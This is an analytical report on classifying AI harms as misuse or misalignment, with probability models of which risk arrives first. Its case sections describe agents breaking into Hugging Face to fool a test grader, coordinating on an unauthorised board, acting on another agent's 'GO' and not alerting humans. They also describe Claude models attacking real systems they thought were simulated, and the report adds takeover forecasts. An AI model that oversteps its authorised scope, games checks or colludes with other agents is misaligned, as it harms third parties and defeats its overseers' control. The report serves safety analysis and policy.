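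Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

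The test contributed to the attack. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon found a way to get the flags without using the specified weakness. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used that weakness. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face partly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

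Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Hugging Face concluded that the intruders wanted answers to the test, and OpenAI also emphasises the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the grader was the stronger motive. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the grader in 97 and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so most agents evidently had both motives. Either way they were trying to cheat, so the difference hardly affects the classification.

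The case for misalignment is unusually strong because the agents wrote down their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part and that it should continue. A few agents declined to join, and one vetoed a plan to use a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Applying the "knowingly" test in the Google DeepMind plan usually requires looking inside the model, but here the relevant information is in what the agents wrote.

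Some agents also took instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. This resembles a prompt injection, except that the instruction came from an agent in the same test and no person involved had intended harm.

OpenAI's contribution was large, and the company's own account is the best source for it:

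- It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In a later experiment, the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.
- Its monitors for the agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.
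- One of its teams had noticed the message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what these signs meant.
- During training, the rate of complex cheating rose, and the training then reinforced it.

The last item is a fault in what training rewarded, but OpenAI believes the message boards arose because the model had learned to cooperate in training tasks that allowed it and then did so where cooperation was forbidden. If both explanations are right, the incident combined reward misspecification with a form of misgeneralisation.

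The independent investigation had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to a few weeks, could redact non-public information from the report, and excluded how the behaviour arose in training from its scope. The investigators could not run the main model. There was so much text that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to assess it, and they found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was assessing. The investigators could read many of the key passages themselves, so these limits leave more doubt about how common each motive was than about whether the agents knew they were out of bounds.

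OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". Public officials have focused on the company. In an August letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote of its "misconduct" and its inability to control dangerous products. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that this makes it a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

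The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. According to Xinhua, California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A separate private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over what it calls "loss of control" events.

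These descriptions are compatible because OpenAI's label describes the agents' behavior, while California's describes the company's. Similarly, if a dog gets through an open gate and bites someone, the owner may be to blame for the gate even if they didn't want the bite. If Bonta proves his allegations, OpenAI was at least negligent and perhaps reckless, even though its agents were misaligned.

### Claude and the simulation that was real

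The Hugging Face agents knew they were attacking a real company, whereas the models in the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 had been given a reason to think they were not.

Anthropic had asked versions of Claude to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. As Anthropic explained in July, the instructions said that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Its searches led it to real systems, which it attacked.

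Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real site and broke into it. TechSpot reports that the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, apparently believing that this was part of the exercise.

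Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later identified a fourth. According to its September assessment, a wider search in which Claude examined 9.2 million suspicious transcripts found no others as serious. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is usual in tests of hacking ability. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its July report that those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

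The testers wanted an attack on an invented target, and nobody meant to harm a real organisation. Anthropic at first accepted the obvious diagnosis of human error. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company mainly blamed the test software and the way people had run it in its July report, and put much less blame on the model's alignment. On this account, Claude made a mistake in the sense that it lacked the information to foresee the harm.

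In September Anthropic changed its mind and judged the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it saw no attempt to hide what they were doing.

Suppose a foreman tells a demolition worker that a building is empty, but the worker then hears voices inside. He should stop and ask. If he goes ahead, the foreman's assurance doesn't fully excuse him, because he now has a reason to doubt it. In Claude's case, the instructions ruled out internet access, so reaching a live website was itself a sign that they were wrong. After that, the harm no longer came only from circumstances hidden from the model. In the terms of the Google DeepMind plan, the reason for the harm had changed from extrinsic to at least partly intrinsic.

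Claude has a reasonable defence, however. As Anthropic points out, designers of hacking tests include realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that a system is real. A model that stopped whenever a simulation looked convincing would be useless for testing. The label depends on how much evidence should have made Claude stop, which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's stricter standard seems right for actions that could damage someone else's property, because stopping to ask is only a minor inconvenience for a tester.

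A separate incident makes the misconfiguration look less important. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet while being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic did not include this incident among the four and planned to assess it separately.

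The espionage campaign is an even more useful comparison because in both cases somebody gave Claude a false account of its situation, and Claude attacked real organisations. The spies lied and the testers were mistaken, but this doesn't affect what Claude could know. Yet Anthropic called the espionage misuse and the test incidents misaligned. If ignoring signs that its targets were real counts against Claude in a botched test, any signs of espionage it ignored should count against it too. The spies' involvement seems to have drawn attention away from the model. The spies also used the public product with its safeguards on, while the testers had turned the safeguards off.

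### Coding the five cases

The table at the end of this section applies three coding rules to the five cases. The coding is this report's own, and no court, company or database has endorsed it. A model failure here means that the system acted against its developer's intent, even if somebody had deceived it. The rules are:

- *Human intent decides.* Record misuse if anyone used the system in order to cause harm. If nobody did, record misalignment if the model failed.
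- *Model failure decides.* Record misalignment if the model failed. If it didn't, record misuse if anyone meant harm.
- *Allow both.* Record every label that applies.

Three rows required a judgement. The coding for Raine assumes that the family's account of the conversations is accurate and that the answers went against ChatGPT's training, neither of which a court has established. It also doesn't count a person who harms himself as a misuser. Anyone who would call him a misuser would change the row to misuse, misalignment and both. The Grok row depends on what xAI trained the model to refuse, which outsiders don't know. The last row follows Anthropic's September assessment. If it followed the company's July diagnosis instead, the incidents would be mistakes under all three rules.

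None of the rules records what the developer did, although OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each made choices that affected the outcome.

| Case | Human intent decides | Model failure decides | Allow both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Misalignment, if the allegations are true | Misalignment, if the allegations are true | Misalignment only, if the allegations are true |
| Espionage with Claude | Misuse | Misalignment | Both |
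| Grok's sexualised images | Misuse | Misalignment if xAI had trained Grok to refuse, otherwise misuse | Both if xAI had trained Grok to refuse, otherwise misuse only |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment only |
| Claude's four test incidents | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment only |

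## How the choice of rule changes which risk appears first

Changing the coding rule reclassifies the espionage with Claude from misuse to misalignment. It can also reverse a forecast that misuse will cause the first disaster, because the forecast depends on which label the rule gives a disaster with both causes.

### Why Amodei expected misuse first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an early and detailed version of this prediction to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them:

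- *Short-term* risks already existed or were about to. They included bias, loss of privacy and misinformation.
- *Medium-term* risks would arrive in two to three years, when people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, especially with biology.
- *Long-term* risks would come from systems that act with more and more autonomy. They might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole.

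Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. Models in 2023 could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from their rate of improvement and saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

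He expected loss of control later because most AI systems of the time only conversed with users. A chatbot can give attackers knowledge they lack long before it can carry out an attack itself. His forecast was therefore mainly about the order in which AI would gain abilities, with expert knowledge coming before autonomy. He added that highly autonomous systems could also be misused or make catastrophic mistakes, so the forecast did not cleanly separate misuse from misalignment.

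Amodei also told the senators that the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He thought long-term risks were too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and that work on nearer risks would be practice for addressing long-term ones. He still wanted tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control, but he gave priority to tests for weapons and other threats to national security.

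Many of the attacks Amodei feared would be mixed-cause harms. Anthropic had already trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology, so an attacker who used one would usually need that training to fail. Amodei also mentioned attackers who might build their own AI, steal a model or repurpose an open one. An attack with a home-made model without refusal training would be misuse only. He had no reason to separate these cases in 2023, because he was asking senators to prevent all of them.

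Anthropic's safety framework gave less support to a strict order of risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally defined levels of capability, matched them with safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In the version that AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and doing AI research autonomously required the same level of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) released a substantially different version that February. In any case, a threshold like this determines when a company adds protection, and a company may guard against two dangers at once without expecting them to arrive together.

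### How the forecast looks in 2026

The two to three years that Amodei gave for large-scale misuse, his medium-term risk, ended in July 2026. Spies used Claude to attack about thirty organisations during that period, which fits his forecast, although the attacks were far less destructive than he feared. But in the last month of the period, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which was a serious warning of the danger he had considered long-term.

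Amodei's views changed quickly during 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still expected the risks in roughly the same order, but much closer together. He described cyber risks as already present, thought biological risks might follow soon, and added that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He proposed compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, without giving misuse priority.

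The attack on Hugging Face shortened Amodei's timeline again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable group of agents, no more misaligned than those in the attack, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

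Paul Christiano, whose 2018 definition makes alignment a matter of what a system is trying to do, gave a starker warning in a public lecture in Toronto that November. He described a high risk that within three years AI systems pursuing goals would take over, controlling what happens on Earth, and that people could no longer stop them. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the chance of a takeover was "something like a coin flip". Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Wells (2026) quotes the lecture at length in *Driverless*.

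In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano says that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) reports that the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month helped to change his mind.

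Christiano's warning is a strong objection to treating loss of control as a distant problem, but it doesn't show which danger comes first, because a misuse catastrophe might be even more likely over the same three years. His definition of a takeover depends on who ends up in control, not who started it. If an AI system seized power on a terrorist's orders and then stopped obeying the terrorist, Christiano could call the result a takeover, while someone who classifies harms by human intent could call it misuse.

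### Two counts that seem to disagree

Counting past incidents might seem a better way to settle the order than comparing forecasts. But two large collections give very different impressions.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35 per cent of all its incidents, and 57 per cent of its 2025 incidents, in the domain of malicious actors. The next largest domain, failures and limitations of AI systems, had 22 per cent of all incidents. MIT probably calculated these figures in late 2025 or early 2026. The 35 per cent represents 426 incidents, which implies a total of about 1,200, and the tracker now covers 1,600. A newer MIT summary still ranks malicious actors first and system failures second, but gives no updated percentages.

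The trend in MIT's data also points towards misuse. A timeline from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents with an intentional cause and the share with a human cause have both risen every year since 2021. Over the same period, the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen, though the number of these incidents may still have grown because the total number of incidents has increased.

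The ROGUE-AI catalogue of incidents involving AI agents gives the opposite impression. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, Wang and colleagues found an attacker in only ten. Most of the growth also came from incidents without an attacker:

| Incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | 50 | 59 |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 |
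| Total | 63 | 136 |

These yearly totals include demonstrations and company tests as well as real-world harm.

### Why the counts differ

The collections cover different kinds of events. The AI Incident Database, which supplies MIT's reports, accepts almost any alleged harm that involves AI, such as a criminal's use of a cloned voice to steal money. The ROGUE-AI catalogue includes an event only if an AI agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or served an attacker, so a fake video on its own would not qualify.

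Wang and colleagues also excluded incidents with malicious owners from the 72. The "attackers" in their figures are therefore mostly outsiders, so the catalogue is a poor source of evidence on ordinary misuse.

But the exclusion does not explain the whole result. Wang and colleagues kept 199 of 244 verified incidents, removing 45 for all reasons combined. Even if all 45 had involved a malicious owner and caused real-world harm, 62 of 117 harmful incidents (53 per cent) would still have had no attacker.

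News coverage affects both collections. Celebrity deepfakes are made to be seen, and fraud victims have reason to report the crime, but a company whose agent deletes its files may prefer to say nothing. Security researchers also publish the attacks they invent. The ROGUE-AI catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 88 of them involved an attacker. The full catalogue has 199 entries, made up of 72 harmful incidents plus demonstrations, company tests and reports of attack campaigns. Of these entries, 109 had an attacker. Whether most entries involve an attacker therefore depends on whether demonstrations count.

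Deepfakes and fraud have a particularly large effect on MIT's figures. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reports, and 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors belong to the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. If MIT left out that subdomain, system failures would overtake malicious actors, accounting for about 30 per cent of the remaining incidents compared with about 11 per cent.

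That is reasonable for someone trying to predict a catastrophe, because a rise in voice-cloning scams is weak evidence of whether terrorists will soon use AI to start an epidemic. It would be a strange way to measure the harm people suffer from AI, since fraud can ruin its victims. Both collections count a minor incident and a serious one equally, so even a perfect count of events would not show which cause produced the most severe harm.

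The ROGUE-AI figures also can't be read as a count of misalignment, because an incident without an attacker may be a mistake. The most common causes among the 72 incidents were acting on the wrong target (23) and using powers nobody had limited (21). Agents went beyond their task in ten incidents and disregarded an explicit instruction in seven. These last two groups look most like misalignment, and together they make up less than a quarter of the total.

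The experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 164 sessions in which recreated incidents again ended in harm. In 64, the agent had read something that revealed the danger before it acted, such as a list of files with no contents. In the other 100, it had apparently seen no such evidence, so "mistake" seems the better label. The agent did not mention the danger before causing the harm in any of the 164 sessions.

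MIT's figures mainly show that people often use AI to deceive each other, while the ROGUE-AI figures mainly show that agents often damage things during ordinary work. Both can be true, and neither is much evidence about the cause of the first catastrophe.

### The same disasters under two rules

A small calculation shows how much the coding rule can matter. Suppose that severe AI disasters happen at random, at these invented rates:

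| Kind of disaster | Yearly rate | Label if human intent decides | Label if model failure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 2% | Misuse | Misuse |
| Misalignment only | 1% | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Mixed | 4% | Misuse | Misalignment |

The three kinds occur independently, and their rates never change. The total rate is 7 per cent a year.

On any given day, then, the chances of misuse-only, misalignment-only and mixed disasters are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 4. The ratio is the same on the day of the first disaster, whenever that comes. If human intent decides the label, misuse-only and mixed disasters both count as misuse, so misuse comes first with probability (2 + 4)/7, or 6/7. If model failure decides, only misuse-only disasters count as misuse, and the probability is 2/7. In this example, the choice of rule alone determines whether misuse or misalignment is more likely to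 come first.

The general formula takes a little more work. Write *u* for the rate of misuse-only disasters, *a* for misalignment only, *m* for mixed, and *S* for their sum. The chance that no disaster has happened by time *t* is e^(−St). The chance that the first one then happens within a very short time d*t*, and is misuse only, is therefore

e^(−St) × u dt

Adding this up over all future times gives u/S, because the integral of e^(−St) from zero to infinity is 1/S. The same reasoning applies to the other two kinds, so the chance that misuse comes first is:

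- (u + m) / (u + a + m) if human intent decides
- u / (u + a + m) if model failure decides

The two differ by m / (u + a + m), the share of disasters that are mixed. In the example, this is 4/7, or about 57 percentage points. A rule that allows both labels would give 2/7 for misuse alone, 1/7 for misalignment alone, and 4/7 for both appearing together.

### When the rule stops mattering

If there are no mixed disasters, the two rules give identical answers. If there are some, the favourite is still the same under both rules when the mixed rate is smaller than the gap between the other two rates. Misuse is the favourite under both if u is greater than a + m, and misalignment is the favourite under both if a is greater than u + m.

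In the example, the misuse and misalignment rates differ by only one percentage point, so a mixed rate of 4 per cent is easily large enough for the choice of rule to change which risk is more likely to appear first. If the mixed rate were 0.5 per cent, misuse would appear first with probability 71 per cent under one rule and 57 per cent under the other, so people who disagreed about the label could still predict the same first risk.

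The two rules also agree on which risk is more likely to come first if the rate of pure misalignment is high enough. Suppose we treat Christiano's 10 per cent as a constant yearly rate of misalignment-only disasters and keep the other two rates. The chance that misuse comes first falls to 37.5 per cent if we classify mixed cases by human intent and 12.5 per cent if we classify them by model failure, so misalignment is more likely to come first under either rule. Someone who accepts his estimate, and thinks that severe misuse is no likelier than in the example, can reject the misuse-first claim without settling the definitions.

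Constant rates do not fit Amodei's original argument, however, because he expected the danger from autonomous systems to start low and grow. In one example that fits it better, misalignment-only disasters are impossible for five years and then happen at 10 per cent a year, while the other rates stay at 2 and 4 per cent. There is a 26 per cent chance of a disaster in the first five years, and if human intent decides the classification, any such disaster counts as misuse. There is a 74 per cent chance that the five years pass without a disaster, and misuse then comes first with probability 6/16. The overall chance that misuse comes first is therefore 0.26 + 0.74 × 6/16, or about 54 per cent. If model failure decides the classification, the same calculation gives about 18 per cent. The choice of rule remains important because of the early years, even though misalignment alone eventually becomes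 the largest danger.

Nobody knows the real rate of mixed disasters, but refusal training probably increases their share. Starting from the original rates, we can suppose that half of the misuse-only disasters would involve models without refusal training. If developers then train those models to refuse, and this prevents half of the disasters involving them, the misuse-only rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent. The disasters that training doesn't prevent now involve a model failure, so the mixed rate rises from 4 to 4.5 per cent.

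The world is safer, because the total risk has fallen from 7 to 6.5 per cent a year. But if harms that involve a model failure are classified as misalignment, the misalignment rate has risen from 5 to 5.5 per cent a year, and the chance that misuse comes first has dropped from 29 to 15 per cent.

### What a new label leaves unchanged

With the original rates, the average wait for the first disaster of any kind is about 14 years, and the chance of at least one within ten years is about 50 per cent. Neither figure depends on the coding rule, because classifying an epidemic as misuse or misalignment doesn't change when it starts or how many people it kills.

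The rule does change the average wait for the first disaster with a particular label:

| Average wait | Human intent decides | Model failure decides |
|---|---|---|
| First disaster called misuse | 17 years | 50 years |
| First disaster called misalignment | 100 years | 20 years |
| First disaster of any kind | 14 years | 14 years |

If two experts classify mixed cases differently, one might say that a misalignment disaster is a century away and the other that it is twenty years away, even though they expect the same events. They would discover this agreement only by asking each other about mixed cases. Two people might also both predict "misuse first" while one expects disasters ten times as often as the other.

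The choice of rule can change which risk appears first, which is a reason to ask forecasters about events they can recognise without deciding who or what is to blame. For example, they could predict whether an AI-assisted attack will kill more than a thousand people by a certain date and, separately, whether anyone will have intended the deaths and whether a model will have acted against its training. Their answers would support predictions under any classification rule.

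### Spending on safeguards

Labels can still affect the number of disasters indirectly, by changing how safety money is spent. Suppose a government divides its safety budget in proportion to the rates in the example. Misuse gets 6/7 of the money if human intent determines the label, but only 2/7 if model failure does. The disasters are the same in both cases, so at least one of these budgets must be badly divided.

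A better method is to compare how many disasters each measure would prevent, which doesn't depend on whether mixed disasters are labelled misuse or misalignment. Halving the number of malicious attempts would cut misuse-only disasters from 2 to 1 per cent a year and mixed ones from 4 to 2, a total of 3 percentage points. Halving the number of model failures would cut mixed disasters by 2 points and misalignment-only ones by half a point, a total of 2.5. If only one measure is affordable, halving model failures is better value when it costs less than five-sixths as much as halving malicious attempts.

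Taking both measures lowers the total by 4.5 points, less than the 5.5-point sum of their separate effects, because either measure alone would stop some of the mixed disasters. A government that already has good protection against malicious users should therefore expect less benefit from further work on jailbreaks, but no less from work on systems that cause harm unprompted.

Treating all model failures as one problem is too simple, though. Better refusals may stop a jailbreak but do nothing about agents that break into another company to cheat on a test. The insecure-code experiments on GPT-4o also suggest that these two kinds of failure can need different remedies. A funder who saw many mixed incidents labeled as misalignment might pay for research on harmful goals when the immediate need was for refusals that still work when a request is worded unusually.

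Defences against prompt injection cannot help when there is no attacker. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in the prompt-injection runs but caused harm in 26 per cent of the runs without an attacker, so a company that tested it only against attackers would have missed most of the danger.

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of the harm. When agents had to get a simulated user's approval before certain actions, none of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence against attackers who adapt to it. Requiring approval also meant fewer completed tasks for GPT-5.6-luna, which finished 7 of 27 (26 per cent), compared with 40 per cent without any defence. A less burdensome measure was to add a warning, naming the hazard and its consequence, to whatever the agent had just read. In situations that otherwise nearly always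 ended in harm, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures to 1 in 40 sessions, but other models still caused harm in up to 62 per cent.

Protecting models from theft keeps them from criminals, and Christiano thinks it would also make it easier for companies to slow down. He argues that if a company delayed a dangerous model today, a rival might steal it and race ahead. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. Constantin reports that he expects this to take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees about the remedy. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but supports slowing development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies and legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

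Even someone who is sure that misuse will come first may have reason to fund other work first, because some protections take much longer to develop than others. If blocking one kind of attack takes six months and learning to control autonomous systems takes five years, work on control has to start earlier unless the danger from those systems is at least four and a half years further away. Amodei's 2023 argument that nearer risks are good practice has some merit, because monitoring and testing help with both kinds of risk. But developers learn little from catching bad users about how to train a system that has no harmful goals, and by Amodei's own September 2026 estimate, they may have little time left to learn it.
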